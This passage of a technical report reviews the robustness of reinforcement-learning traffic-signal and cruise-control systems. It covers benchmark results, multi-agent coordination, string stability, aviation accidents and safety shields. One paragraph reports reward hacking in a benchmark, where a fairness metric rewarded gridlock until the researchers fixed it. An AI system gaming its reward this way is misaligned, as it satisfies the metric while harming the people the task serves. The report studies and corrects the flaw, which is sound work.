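| Objective | The controller's usual reward | A different mix of goals, hidden from the controller | 4 |

The team applied these 33 settings to ten road networks, each with between one and 16 signals, from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Only the four American networks had the signal plans needed to test the phase rules. In each setting, the team ran two learned controllers, an ordinary DQN and PressLight, first without any remedy and then with the remedies designed for that setting. It tested 18 remedies in total. The controllers performed worse under all four sources of difference, but the size of the loss did not predict how much of it a remedy could undo.

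### Signals that respond late

Delay did the most damage. Suppose a request takes effect after 20 seconds, the controller decides every ten seconds, and ten cars are waiting on the main road. The controller requests a green at 0 seconds, and the light changes at 20. One car then leaves every two seconds, so the queue is empty at 40 seconds. But the controller detects ten cars at 20 seconds and five at 30, so it requests more green both times. It requests a switch at 40 seconds, but the light doesn't change until 60, so the main road has a green light for 20 seconds with no cars left to use it.

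A controller can avoid this by predicting the queue. At 20 seconds, its last two requests are already set to keep the main road green until 40, so it can predict that the queue will be gone by then and request the switch immediately. Two of the remedies, Delayed-Q and PRLight, use learned predictions of this kind and removed most of the damage. They assumed a delay of 20 seconds but still worked well when the real delay was as long as 60.

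Training a policy with the delay but without a prediction helped far less. One likely reason is that the right action for ten waiting cars depends on which requests are already on their way, and a policy given only the current queue lacks that information.

The phase rules did much less damage, and the remedies undid most of that too, especially when combined with a shield that replaces forbidden requests.

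### Detectors that miss vehicles

Real detectors often perform worse than simulated ones. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported nothing and the rest lost 29% of their measurements on average. Cameras cover about 60 metres from the stop line, and wire loops at most about 35.

Engineers can respond in two main ways. With state estimation, they try to work out what the detector missed. A detector that covers 20 metres of a lane registers about three cars, but if twelve cars a minute usually arrive and the light has been red for 50 seconds, about ten are probably waiting. The benchmark's version, called reconstruction, uses a neural network to estimate the full reading from a degraded one. With domain randomisation, engineers train the policy under many different faults so that it learns to cope with all of them, and leave the readings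 uncorrected. In the benchmark, each training run had its own random combination of errors, dead detectors and viewing distance.

Reconstruction had the best typical result of the sensing remedies, but no remedy was reliable. At one junction in Bullhead City, limiting the detectors to 100 metres raised the DQN's average travel time to 2,333 seconds, and only 81 vehicles got through in an hour instead of the usual 1,370 or so. Reconstruction cut travel time to 127 seconds, the same as with perfect detectors. The fixed max-pressure rule was slightly faster with the same limited view, at 123 seconds.

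A junction in Cologne had the opposite result. When each lane's detector had a 50% chance of being stuck at zero, the DQN without any remedy took 102 seconds, slightly better than fixed timing at 114. Every remedy made it worse, with times from 213 to 440 seconds. The remedies had trained with failure rates of only 10 to 30%, which may partly explain this. With reconstruction, the worst of them, about half the usual traffic got through. The average queue reported for that case is zero, presumably because the program counted vehicles with the failed detectors, which would also have shown an empty junction to a control room that relied on them.

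Limited viewing distance had the largest typical effect of all the sensing faults, and sensor failure the smallest. The effect of a remedy could also depend on the junction. With a 100-metre view, domain randomisation cut travel time at the Bullhead City junction from 2,333 to 139 seconds, but raised it from 36 to 154 seconds at a quiet junction in Ingolstadt.

Fixed timing uses no detectors, so detector faults can't affect it. The benchmark's fixed plan was crude, giving each phase 30 seconds in turn. But when detectors covered only 10 metres, it beat the DQN with no remedy applied on seven of the ten networks. Even if engineers could pick the best remedy for each network after seeing the results, fixed timing would still beat the DQN on five.

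Choosing a different learned controller does not solve the problem either. In Bullhead City, with random errors of the same size in the readings, the DQN took 1,448 seconds at the single junction and PressLight took 138. On the network of three junctions, the DQN took 437 seconds and PressLight took 2,114. Anyone able to falsify a controller's sensor data could exploit such weaknesses.

### Slower drivers and different goals

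In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6. A stationary car then needs about 8.9 seconds to cover its first 20 metres, compared with 3.9 in training, so fewer cars get through a green light of the usual length. Four of the five remedies for changes in driving, including domain randomisation and a method that estimates how people now drive, recovered about the same amount of the lost performance. The fifth, an early method for altering simulated actions so that their results match the real ones, recovered almost none.

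A change of objective is harder to correct because the controller may never detect it. In the benchmark, the hidden objectives gave most weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness, and each remedy received only a total score after an hour of traffic. Goals that stay the same can also cause trouble, as when the engine researchers at Aachen had to readjust their reward for real hardware.

One remedy, reward inference, works out the hidden weights from these totals. Suppose the score is minus a weighted sum of queues and waiting time. One test policy has a queue of 4 and a wait of 6, and scores −8. Another has a queue of 6 and a wait of 2, and scores −5. Then

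$$4w_1+6w_2=8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6w_1+2w_2=5$$

so the queue has a weight of 0.5 and the wait a weight of 1. The program then trains a new policy in the simulator with those weights.

Of the three remedies for a changed objective, only reward inference did better than leaving the policy alone. The other two, which searched among possible weights without inferring the real ones, did worse. But the comparison is uneven, because only reward inference kept the original policy among its candidates and chose whichever scored best, so it could never do worse than no remedy. The other two methods could have done the same.

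Knowing the weights also doesn't help much if the simulator can't calculate the quantities they apply to. CityFlow has no model of emissions, so a policy can reduce them there only through a related measure such as queues. SUMO can estimate emissions, but its cars never collide at a junction because they make an emergency stop instead. The researchers therefore measured safety by counting conflicts, in which a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. For example, a car 9 metres behind another and travelling 7 metres per second faster would hit it in about 1.3 seconds (9/7), so this counts as a conflict. This measure covers only rear-end conflicts, so it can't show whether a policy makes crashes between crossing vehicles more likely.

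The researchers also found reward hacking in their own benchmark. Their original fairness measure compared how many vehicles each approach road had sent through the junction. In gridlock every road sends almost none, so a gridlocked policy got a nearly perfect score, better than that of a fair one. They added a penalty for waiting time to correct this.

### A simulator in place of a street

SUMO is still a simulator, so the benchmark includes only the differences that the researchers thought of. The benchmark has no pedestrians or cyclists. Apart from the combined sensor faults, it tests one difference at a time, although a real street could have late signals, broken detectors and snow at once.

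Each result also comes from a single training run, and in the failure tests the broken detectors seem to have been drawn only once. The Cologne junction had the same travel time whether 5% or 20% of detectors were supposed to fail, probably because the same ones failed in both tests. A different draw might have changed the result considerably.

The benchmark's rules were generous to most of the remedies. Each remedy could use up to 100 hours of traffic in the stand-in for the street, and the published figure for every remedy except a changed objective is the average of its five best versions in testing. An agency experimenting only during two rush hours each weekday would need ten weeks to collect 100 hours. The losses that remain after a remedy could therefore easily be larger on a real road than the benchmark suggests.

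### Blocked lanes

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, tested how learned signals cope with accidents and roadworks. In each simulated hour they blocked lanes at two random places. Drivers slowed to 8 kilometres per hour near a blockage, and some changed route after noticing the delay or hearing about it from the radio, a road sign or an app. The researchers compared four learned controllers with simpler ones, including a "greedy" rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. These are the average travel times with incidents:

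| Network | Fixed timing | Greedy rule | Best learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid, 16 junctions | 214 s | 161 s | 187 s |
| Cologne corridor, 3 junctions | 117 s | 158 s | 127 s |
| Cologne region, 8 junctions | 129 s | 93 s | 102 s |
| Ingolstadt region, 21 junctions | 309 s | 334 s | 263 s |

On three of these four networks, one of the two simple methods beat every learned controller, even though the learned controllers' figures come from their best stretch of training. On the Cologne corridor, fixed timing also won when there were no incidents, by 76 seconds to 88. Learned control was clearly better only in the Ingolstadt region, the largest and most irregular network.

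Training on incidents did not reliably improve the controllers' performance during incidents. Nguyen and colleagues trained three of the controllers both with and without incidents, then tested them on incidents across five networks. The controllers trained on incidents did better in only seven of the 15 comparisons. The researchers suggest that these controllers adapted too closely to the particular blockages used in training.

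Controllers were also allowed to keep learning after incidents began. On the grid, travel time under one controller rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 and then recovered unsteadily, while the other two controllers got worse over time. In the Ingolstadt region, a controller with regional managers above the individual junctions adapted, and its travel time settled at about 303 seconds. But this phase lasted 1,400 simulated hours, or 58 days without a break, with two incidents every hour.

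### Unfamiliar traffic patterns

A new school or a closed bridge can change which turns drivers make, creating conditions that were not in a policy's training even without an accident. Kwesiga and colleagues tested the effect of such changes at an invented four-way junction. Their baseline was actuated control with timings optimised for each traffic pattern, which is stronger than the baseline in most studies.

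The researchers trained one policy on a single traffic pattern and another on three. On a pattern used to train both, both policies beat actuated control on every movement, with average delays 11.1% to 31.7% lower. On the least familiar pattern, the policy trained on one pattern caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic going straight on and turning left. The policy trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements but was slightly worse for left turns from the north and south, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour each. The researchers note that minimising total delay can give such small flows less priority.

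Variety in training therefore seems to help with changes in demand, although it did not reliably help with incidents. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the three training patterns was much closer to the test pattern (a distance of 0.349, where 0 means identical) than the pattern used in single-pattern training was (0.603).

The policies also received vehicle counts for every lane, with no sensor faults. The researchers chose traffic levels at which a better controller could make a difference. In light traffic, minimum greens largely determine the timings, and when traffic far exceeds capacity, most phases run to their maximum under either kind of control. The advantage would therefore probably be smaller over a whole day.

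### Training for the worst mix of conditions

Domain randomisation usually trains a policy to do well on average over the conditions in its simulations. Distributionally robust training allows for the possibility that the designer has misjudged how common those conditions are:

$$\text{randomised: }\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]\qquad\quad\text{robust: }\max_\pi\;\min_{q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

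Here ξ is a set of conditions, such as rain with two failed detectors, and J is the expected total reward of policy π under those conditions. The distribution p is the designer's estimate of how often each set of conditions occurs, and U contains other plausible estimates. Robust training looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate in U.

Suppose two policies produce these average delays:

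| Conditions | Share of hours | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 20 s | 26 s |
| Rain | 9% | 30 s | 34 s |
| Blocked lane | 1% | 200 s | 80 s |

Over all hours, A averages 22.7 seconds and B 27.3, so A does better on average. But suppose each kind of hour could be up to ten times as common as the designer thinks. The worst mix is then 10% blocked lanes and 90% rain, under which A averages 47 seconds and B 38.6, so robust training would choose B. Averaging only the worst tenth of hours, which is the conditional value at risk applied to traffic conditions, gives the same answer.

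In exchange for this protection, drivers wait longer under B in 99 hours out of 100. If the designer makes U too broad, the policy is trained for disasters that will never happen and controls ordinary traffic badly. The training also gives no protection against conditions missing from the list. Al Rafi and colleagues did not include distributionally robust training among their 18 remedies, so the benchmark gives no evidence of how well it works for signals.

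Even honestly reported averages can hide rare failures. Nguyen and colleagues trained one of their controllers without incidents and tested it over 100 runs with incidents on a corridor in Ingolstadt. It averaged 185 seconds, with a standard deviation of 168. Ninety runs at 130 seconds and ten at 680 would give almost the same figures. The max-pressure rule averaged 137 seconds in the same test, with a standard deviation of 43.

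A fault that appears in one hour out of 100 has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten one-hour tests and a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 such tests. It would appear about every four days in round-the-clock service.

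## When controllers work against each other

A controller can pass every test at its own junction and still make traffic worse at neighbouring junctions. This can happen even if its detectors work, its simulator was accurate and its reward measures local delay correctly.

### Two junctions on a short road

Suppose a short road joins two junctions, A and B, and each has traffic to send towards the other. Each controller can release this traffic or hold some of it back. The resulting delays, in vehicle-minutes, are:

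| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 10, B 10 | A 16, B 6 |
| **A releases** | A 6, B 16 | A 13, B 13 |

Releasing cuts A's delay from 10 vehicle-minutes to 6 if B holds back, and from 16 to 13 if B also releases. The same is true of B. Two controllers that each minimise their own delay will therefore both release, for a total of 26 vehicle-minutes, although the total would have been 20 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each release reduces delay by 3 or 4 vehicle-minutes at the junction that makes it and adds 6 or 7 at the other, but a local reward counts only the reduction.

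On a real street, much of the delay comes from queues that reach back into the junction behind. At 7 metres per queued car, a single-lane road of 140 metres holds 20 cars. If 15 are already waiting there and junction A releases 10 more, the last five stop in the middle of the junction. When the cross street gets its green, they block its traffic, and 15 cars might otherwise have crossed in a 30-second green.

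Economists measure this kind of inefficiency with the price of anarchy, the combined loss when everyone chooses selfishly divided by the lowest possible total. For the two junctions it is 26/20, or 1.3. In the standard example, drivers choose between two roads. One always takes 60 minutes, and the other takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. If half the drivers used each road, the average would fall to its minimum of 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio for selfish routing is never higher than this if the travel time on every road rises in a straight line with traffic.

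The junction game has no such limit. Suppose blocked junctions raised the delay to 50 each when both release, and to 60 for a junction that holds back alone. Releasing would still be the best choice for each junction, and the total delay would be five times the minimum.

Signals repeat this choice all day, which could in principle make cooperation worthwhile. If A released once and B responded by releasing at every step from then on, A would gain 4 once and lose 3 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses total 27. But B would have to learn to punish A, A would have to learn that B does so, and drivers would have to wait while the punishment lasted.

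### Learning beside other learners

Q-learning, the method that deep Q-networks (DQNs) approximate, provably converges to the right values if a controller stores a separate estimate for every state and action, tries every action in every state often enough, and adjusts its estimates in suitably shrinking steps. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same probabilities of what comes next. A neighbouring controller that is also learning breaks this assumption, a problem called non-stationarity.

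Suppose B holds back 90% of the time early in training. A then estimates the average penalty for releasing as 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 13 = 6.7. Later B learns to release 90% of the time, and A's average penalty for the same action rises to 12.3. Nothing at junction A has changed, but its estimate is now wrong, and so is the stored experience that a DQN keeps learning from. A's best choice stays the same in this game, but in other games it may change, and two learners can keep adjusting to each other without ever settling.

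A single controller for the whole network would avoid the problem, but it would have too many options. With 25 junctions and five phases at each, it would have to choose among 5²⁵ combinations, about 300 quadrillion, at every decision. Researchers therefore usually give each junction its own learner and look for ways to coordinate the learners.

In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared coordinated and independent learners in a simulation of 30 signals in Monaco at peak hour. Two of their four learned controllers used Q-learning and two used actor-critic training, in which one network chooses the phase and another estimates future reward. They also tested a greedy rule that involves no learning, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. Each learned controller trained for about 1,400 simulated hours.

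| Controller | Delay per vehicle at a junction | Delay per trip | Trips completed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated actor-critic | 23.5 s | 114 s | 0.67 |
| Independent actor-critic | 60.7 s | 165 s | 0.62 |
| Greedy rule | 65.5 s | 144 s | 0.54 |
| Independent Q-learning, linear | 100.3 s | 207 s | 0.44 |
| Independent Q-learning, neural network | 127.0 s | 360 s | 0.28 |

Coordination cut the delay at junctions by 61% compared with the independent actor-critic learners. Without coordination, learning had little benefit, since the greedy rule beat both kinds of Q-learning and had shorter trip delays than the independent actor-critic learners. Chu and colleagues suggest that junctions on the edge of the network sent as much traffic as they could towards the centre, which then jammed. This is the same problem as in the two-junction game, but with more junctions.

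Selfish rewards cannot explain the whole difference, however, because even the independent actor-critic learners trained on the total reward of the network. They also received traffic readings from neighbouring junctions. The coordinated learners received their neighbours' latest action probabilities as well, and their reward gave less weight to distant junctions.

### Paying a junction for its own effect

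A shared reward gives every junction the same number, usually the sum of all the local rewards. This removes the conflict in the two-junction game, because a junction that releases alone raises the total from 20 to 22. But in a large network the total is a poor measure of any one decision. Suppose a good decision at one junction saves 2 vehicle-minutes, while events elsewhere make the total vary with a standard deviation of 50. The controller would need about 625 trials before the random error in its average was as small as the effect of the decision.

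Chu and colleagues reduced this noise with a spatial discount factor α, which works over distance as the ordinary discount factor works over time:

$$\tilde r_i=\sum_{d}\;\sum_{j:\,\text{dist}(i,j)=d}\alpha^{d}\,r_j$$

Each junction counts its own reward in full, the rewards of adjacent junctions multiplied by α, those two junctions away multiplied by α², and so on. With α = 0, each junction counts only its own reward, and with α = 1, all share one reward. The Monaco experiment used 0.75. In the two-junction game, A's penalty is then 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5 if both hold back and 6 + 0.75 × 16 = 18 if only A releases, so A holds back. If α were below two thirds, A would do better to release while B held back. Designers have to find a suitable value by experiment, and it may differ between networks.

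A difference reward isolates the contribution of each junction more directly:

$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(d_i,a_{-i})$$

G is the total reward, aᵢ is what junction i did, a₋ᵢ is what all the others did, and dᵢ is a default action for junction i. The junction's difference reward is the actual total minus the total if it had taken its default action and the others had acted as they did. If the default is to hold back, a junction that releases receives −2 if the other holds back (−22 minus −20) and −4 if the other releases (−26 minus −22). Holding back always gives 0, so both hold back. The second term does not depend on what the junction did, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the total. If both terms use the same random arrivals, most of the noise from the rest of the network cancels out.

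The second term of a difference reward is hard to calculate because it describes something that never happened. A simulator can calculate it by running the step again with the default action, but an exact calculation for 30 junctions takes 30 extra runs per step. On the street, a program could only estimate it from a model. A difference reward is also no better than the total it is based on, so if the total leaves out pedestrians, the controllers will coordinate without taking them into account.

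More recent methods learn which neighbours matter. A controller that sees only local traffic tends to act short-sightedly, so *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives each junction a network that weighs the states and actions of its neighbours. On a simulated New York grid of 196 junctions, its average travel time was 748 seconds, compared with 1,180 under the max-pressure rule and 1,507 under fixed timing. The closest competitor, SocialLight, took 772 seconds. It estimates how much each junction contributes to its neighbourhood, an idea close to the difference reward. CoordLight's advantage was large over fixed rules but small over other coordinated learners. But the simulation allowed greens of three seconds, shorter than a normal minimum green, and the researchers trained a separate policy for each traffic pattern.

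Coordination learned on one traffic pattern can work badly on another. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) trained nine signals on a grid modelled on central Athens, with a shared reward and evenly spread traffic. They then trained another network to choose the mixture of eight traffic patterns that caused the most waiting, and retrained the signals on those mixtures. Queues became up to 51% shorter on the patterns that the original policy handled worst. Some of the gain may have come from more varied training. On the Monaco network, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) reports that robust retraining cut the average queue under a coordinated actor-critic controller from 19.35 to 13.69.

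All these results come from simulators. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RL as mostly untested in the more complex conditions of real signal control. Any method that exchanges data between junctions also needs a fallback for when the link fails. A council that shares rewards among its own signals may still push queues into the next town.

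### Cruise control and string stability

Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which does not learn, can also work well in each car but badly across a line of cars. A good ACC settles at the right distance behind a car driving at a steady speed, a property called local stability. String stability, a stricter requirement, means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back through the line.

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give the mathematical condition. For small changes around steady driving, the acceleration of a following car is approximately

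$$\dot v = a\,\Delta s + b\,\Delta v_{\text{own}} + c\,\Delta v_{\text{ahead}}$$

Here Δs is the change in the gap, and the other two terms contain the changes in the car's own speed and in the speed of the car ahead. The line is string stable if

$$a>0,\qquad b<0,\qquad b^2-c^2\ge 2a$$

If the last inequality fails, some disturbances grow from car to car.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a leader that changed speed on a fixed schedule. The manufacturers' software was secret, so the researchers fitted a simple formula to the cars' behaviour. Leaving out the sensor delay, it is

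$$\dot v=k_1\,(s-\eta-Tv)+k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}}-v)$$

The car aims for a gap s equal to a standstill distance η plus a time gap T multiplied by its speed v. The number k₁ is how strongly it corrects the gap, and k₂ is how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. Putting these into the condition gives

$$k_1T^2+2k_2T\ge 2$$

For a full-size saloon on its shortest setting, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and T was 0.819 seconds. The left side is then about 0.59, and on the longest setting it is about 0.74, both far below 2. Sensor delay reduces stability further, and Gunter and colleagues, who included it, found all seven models string unstable on both settings.

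In a road test to check this result, seven saloons of this model, all on the shortest setting, followed a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each car braked harder than the one ahead. The drop in speed grew from 6 miles per hour to 25, an average increase of about 23% per car. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and left the driver in control. The fitted formula had predicted a drop of only 21 miles per hour, so it probably understated the problem.

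The formula also suggests why manufacturers accept this. With the same k₁ and k₂, the saloon would need a time gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, even without sensor delay. At 50 miles per hour, its gap would grow from 26 to 64 metres, and other drivers would move into it. Or it could keep the short gap and respond more than three times as strongly to speed differences, which passengers would probably find jerky. Korbmacher and colleagues also conclude from their review that manufacturers put individual comfort and smooth driving first.

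Later tests mostly agree with Gunter and colleagues. The review describes a 2021 test of ten cars in Hungary that again found instability, and a drive of almost 500 kilometres on public roads in which lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. Other data show that longer time gaps improve stability. Whether ACC is worse than human driving is less certain. Korbmacher and colleagues say it often is, but Gunter and colleagues did not compare their cars with human drivers. People also create jams when nothing blocks the road, as 22 drivers did on a circular track in 2008.

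Some newer cars may have a more basic fault. In November 2023, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 kilometres in Germany. When one of them followed a car moving at constant speed, its own speed kept rising and falling by about 0.9 metres per second, with a period of 27 seconds. Smoothing out this oscillation would have saved the car only about 1% of its fuel, so its owner might never notice the cost. But in simulation, the same oscillation in the lead car raised typical acceleration by 50% in a line of five cars and by 111% in a line of 20.

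Electric cars may do better. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared 269 pairs of cars with an electric follower and 57 with a combustion follower. It found that, under ACC, the electric cars drove more smoothly and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. Results from pairs do not show that a long line of electric cars would be string stable, and some of the difference may come from the manufacturers' software.

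### Radio links and a layer above the cars

Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link through which a car receives the speed and planned movements of the car ahead before its radar detects a change. In a 2014 test that Korbmacher and colleagues review, four cars were string unstable under ordinary ACC and stable with the link. Another test cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds, compared with the usual 1.1 to 2.2. A link to the car immediately ahead provides much of the benefit, so the whole line does not have to be connected.

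Both cars need compatible equipment, though. If 30% of cars have it and traffic is randomly mixed, only 9% of cars are equipped and follow another equipped car. If two rival groups of manufacturers each supply half of the equipped cars and their systems cannot communicate, the share falls to 4.5%. The other equipped cars have to drive as if they had no link. A car that loses its link while following at 0.6 seconds must also open the gap quickly without starting a new wave.

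A coordinating layer adjusts the settings of each car's controller without replacing it. *Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024), from a project by General Motors and the University of California, Berkeley, describes a policy trained to set the time gap that connected cars keep on each stretch of road, based on traffic near a motorway merge. Larger gaps before the merge give joining cars room, so fewer drivers have to brake. The policy can only lengthen the default gap, and each car's own adaptive cruise control still keeps it at a safe distance. In a simulation of two kilometres of Interstate 24, the system improved traffic flow compared with human driving.

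A policy that kept vehicles from entering the simulated road would raise the average speed of those already on it, much as parking cars on the ramp did in the motorway experiments of Pan and colleagues. To keep this from inflating the measured average, the researchers counted vehicles waiting to enter as having a speed of zero.

Veksler and colleagues assume that all connected cars share the goal of reducing congestion, and suggest incentives to bring this about. Without incentives, private owners would have the same reasons to switch the system off as with the wave-damping controller from the Nashville test, and many of the drivers who benefit would be in rival manufacturers' cars.

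### Two functions, one actuator

Controllers inside a single car can also conflict, often because several functions share the engine, the brakes or the steering. Engineers call it feature interaction when functions that work correctly alone behave badly together. Suppose cruise control requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to regain its set speed, while automatic emergency braking requests −6 because a pedestrian has stepped out. If the car averaged the two requests, it would accelerate at −2.5 and, from 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), stop in 45 metres instead of 19.

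The usual remedy is a fixed priority rule, such as emergency braking overriding cruise control, or the driver's brake pedal overriding the accelerator. Such a rule is easy to read and test, but someone has to foresee each conflict. With 20 functions there are 190 pairs to consider, and some conflicts involve three functions or arise through the car's motion between functions that share no parts. For instance, one function may brake a wheel to keep the car straight while another adds engine power because the car has slowed.

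A learned controller can make a hidden conflict worse by adapting to it. Suppose a policy trains in a car whose traction control always cuts its torque requests by 20%. To get 100 newton-metres, the policy learns to request 125. If a software update later removes the cut, the car receives the full 125 and accelerates harder than intended, although the policy has not changed. A milder version of this happened with the hydrogen engine at Aachen, where the policy kept raising a load target that the predictive controller could not meet within its limits. Engineers who change one function should therefore retest any learned policy that trained alongside it.

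### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zürich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

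The two TCAS units had communicated and chosen opposite directions, as designed. The controller's instruction would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But his equipment did not show him what TCAS had advised, and he was working alone at two workstations while technicians serviced the telephone and warning systems. The rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction pilots should follow. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that the collision avoidance advisory takes priority over the controller's instruction, a rule ACAS X now depends on.

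### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the horizontal tail using the same actuator that pilots control with switches on the control column. It was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft flew at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The original version relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

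On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds after they released the switches MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

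Pilots could lose control even if they reversed most of each MCAS movement, because the remainder added up. MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. If pilots undid only 2 degrees of that, the tail would be 4 degrees out of position after eight rounds. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and stop it, but the Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS. The revised system compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column.

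TCAS and MCAS both followed fixed rules that engineers wrote, so replacing a learned policy with fixed rules does not by itself prevent this kind of accident. In each case the danger came from how the device interacted with the people who shared its task, and tests of the device alone could easily miss it. Such interactions would be harder to check in a learned controller. An engineer could read in the specification that MCAS would act again after five seconds, but would have to test a neural network to discover similar behavior.

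After Überlingen, regulators gave TCAS priority over the controller's instruction, but after the 737 MAX crashes they required changes that gave pilots more power over MCAS. A rule that always favours the human, or always the computer, would have been wrong in one of these cases. TCAS had current information about both aircraft and a link between them, while MCAS was acting on a broken sensor that the pilots could have overruled. A rule that gives one side priority therefore needs a check on whether that side has sound information.

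### Rules that hold between rivals

Shared and difference rewards suit signals that belong to one city. Rival carmakers have no reason to train their cars to reduce delays for each other's customers, and they would not readily share the software needed to calculate a difference reward. A road authority could apply the same idea by charging each vehicle a toll for the delay it causes others, but it would need a traffic model that all the companies accepted. A coordinating layer needs an operator whose instructions every manufacturer's cars follow, and radio links need a common standard.

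A limit on each car's behaviour needs much less agreement. If every car reacts only to the one ahead, the total amplification of a small disturbance along the line is the product of each car's amplification. Seven cars that each enlarge it by 23% make it about four times as large, and seven that each shrink it by 5% reduce it by 30%. If no model were allowed to amplify a disturbance at any frequency, any mixture of makes would be string stable for small disturbances. A regulator could test each model by having it follow a lead car, much as Gunter and colleagues did, without seeing any software. The max-pressure rule has a similar advantage for signals, since each junction follows a local rule and the theorem covers the network.

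The formula describes only small changes in speed, so this calculation does not cover hard braking. Manufacturers would also have to give up some of the short gaps or smooth responses that their customers like, and a company that did so alone would lose sales to its competitors.

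## Safety layers that can overrule the controller

A limit on how a car or a signal may behave protects people only if something enforces it when the controller breaks it. Traffic signals have had a device for this, the conflict monitor, for decades. It sits in the roadside cabinet, separate from the controller that chooses the phases, and can switch the whole junction to flashing lights by itself. The safety layers researchers have designed for learned policies can enforce many more rules, but they also rely on more assumptions.

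### The conflict monitor

The monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps. A technician sets it up with a list of the pairs of movements that may have green or yellow at the same time. Sixteen signal channels form 120 pairs, so an engineer can check every one. If the monitor detects voltage on the green or yellow wires of two movements that are not a permitted pair, it operates a relay that switches the lamps from the controller to a separate flasher. The American NEMA standard requires the monitor to react to a conflict that lasts 0.45 seconds and to ignore any shorter than 0.2 seconds, so that electrical noise does not trigger it. Drivers then see flashing red on every approach, or flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road, until a technician resets the monitor by hand.

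The device is reliable partly because it measures the dangerous condition directly, without needing a model of traffic. Drivers also already know how to handle its fallback.

However, the monitor cannot detect a bad timing plan. Many monitors check that each yellow lasts at least about 2.7 seconds. A driver travelling at 25 metres per second who takes a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 129 metres to stop. A driver slightly closer than that when the light turns yellow has to continue, and takes about 5 seconds to reach the stop line. A plan with a 3-second yellow would pass the monitor's check and send that driver through a red light. A plan that never gave the side street a green would also pass.

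### Shields

A shield can enforce rules about waiting as well as conflicting greens. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer writes a rule in a formal language, for example that nobody may wait more than 120 seconds for a green. The designer also describes the junction as a finite list of states, each defined by details such as which phase is running and how long each movement has waited.

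A program then marks every state that breaks the rule. Next, it marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Every remaining state has at least one action that keeps the junction in unmarked states. In service, the shield allows only those actions.

Suppose a signal makes a decision every 10 seconds, each change takes 6 seconds of clearance, and each green lasts at least 14 seconds. A driver on the side street and a pedestrian start waiting at the same moment and need different phases. If the signal starts changing for one of them at 100 seconds, that green runs from 106 to 120, and the other's cannot start before 126. The shield therefore has to force the first change at 90 seconds. Both waits would still be within the limit at the next decision, so a check that covered only that decision would intervene too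 late.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to apply such a rule. Masking lets the policy choose only from the allowed actions. Replacement checks the chosen action and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Projection substitutes the allowed action closest to the one the policy chose. All three kept the system safe in the paper's tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and replacement performed best on average across five RL algorithms.

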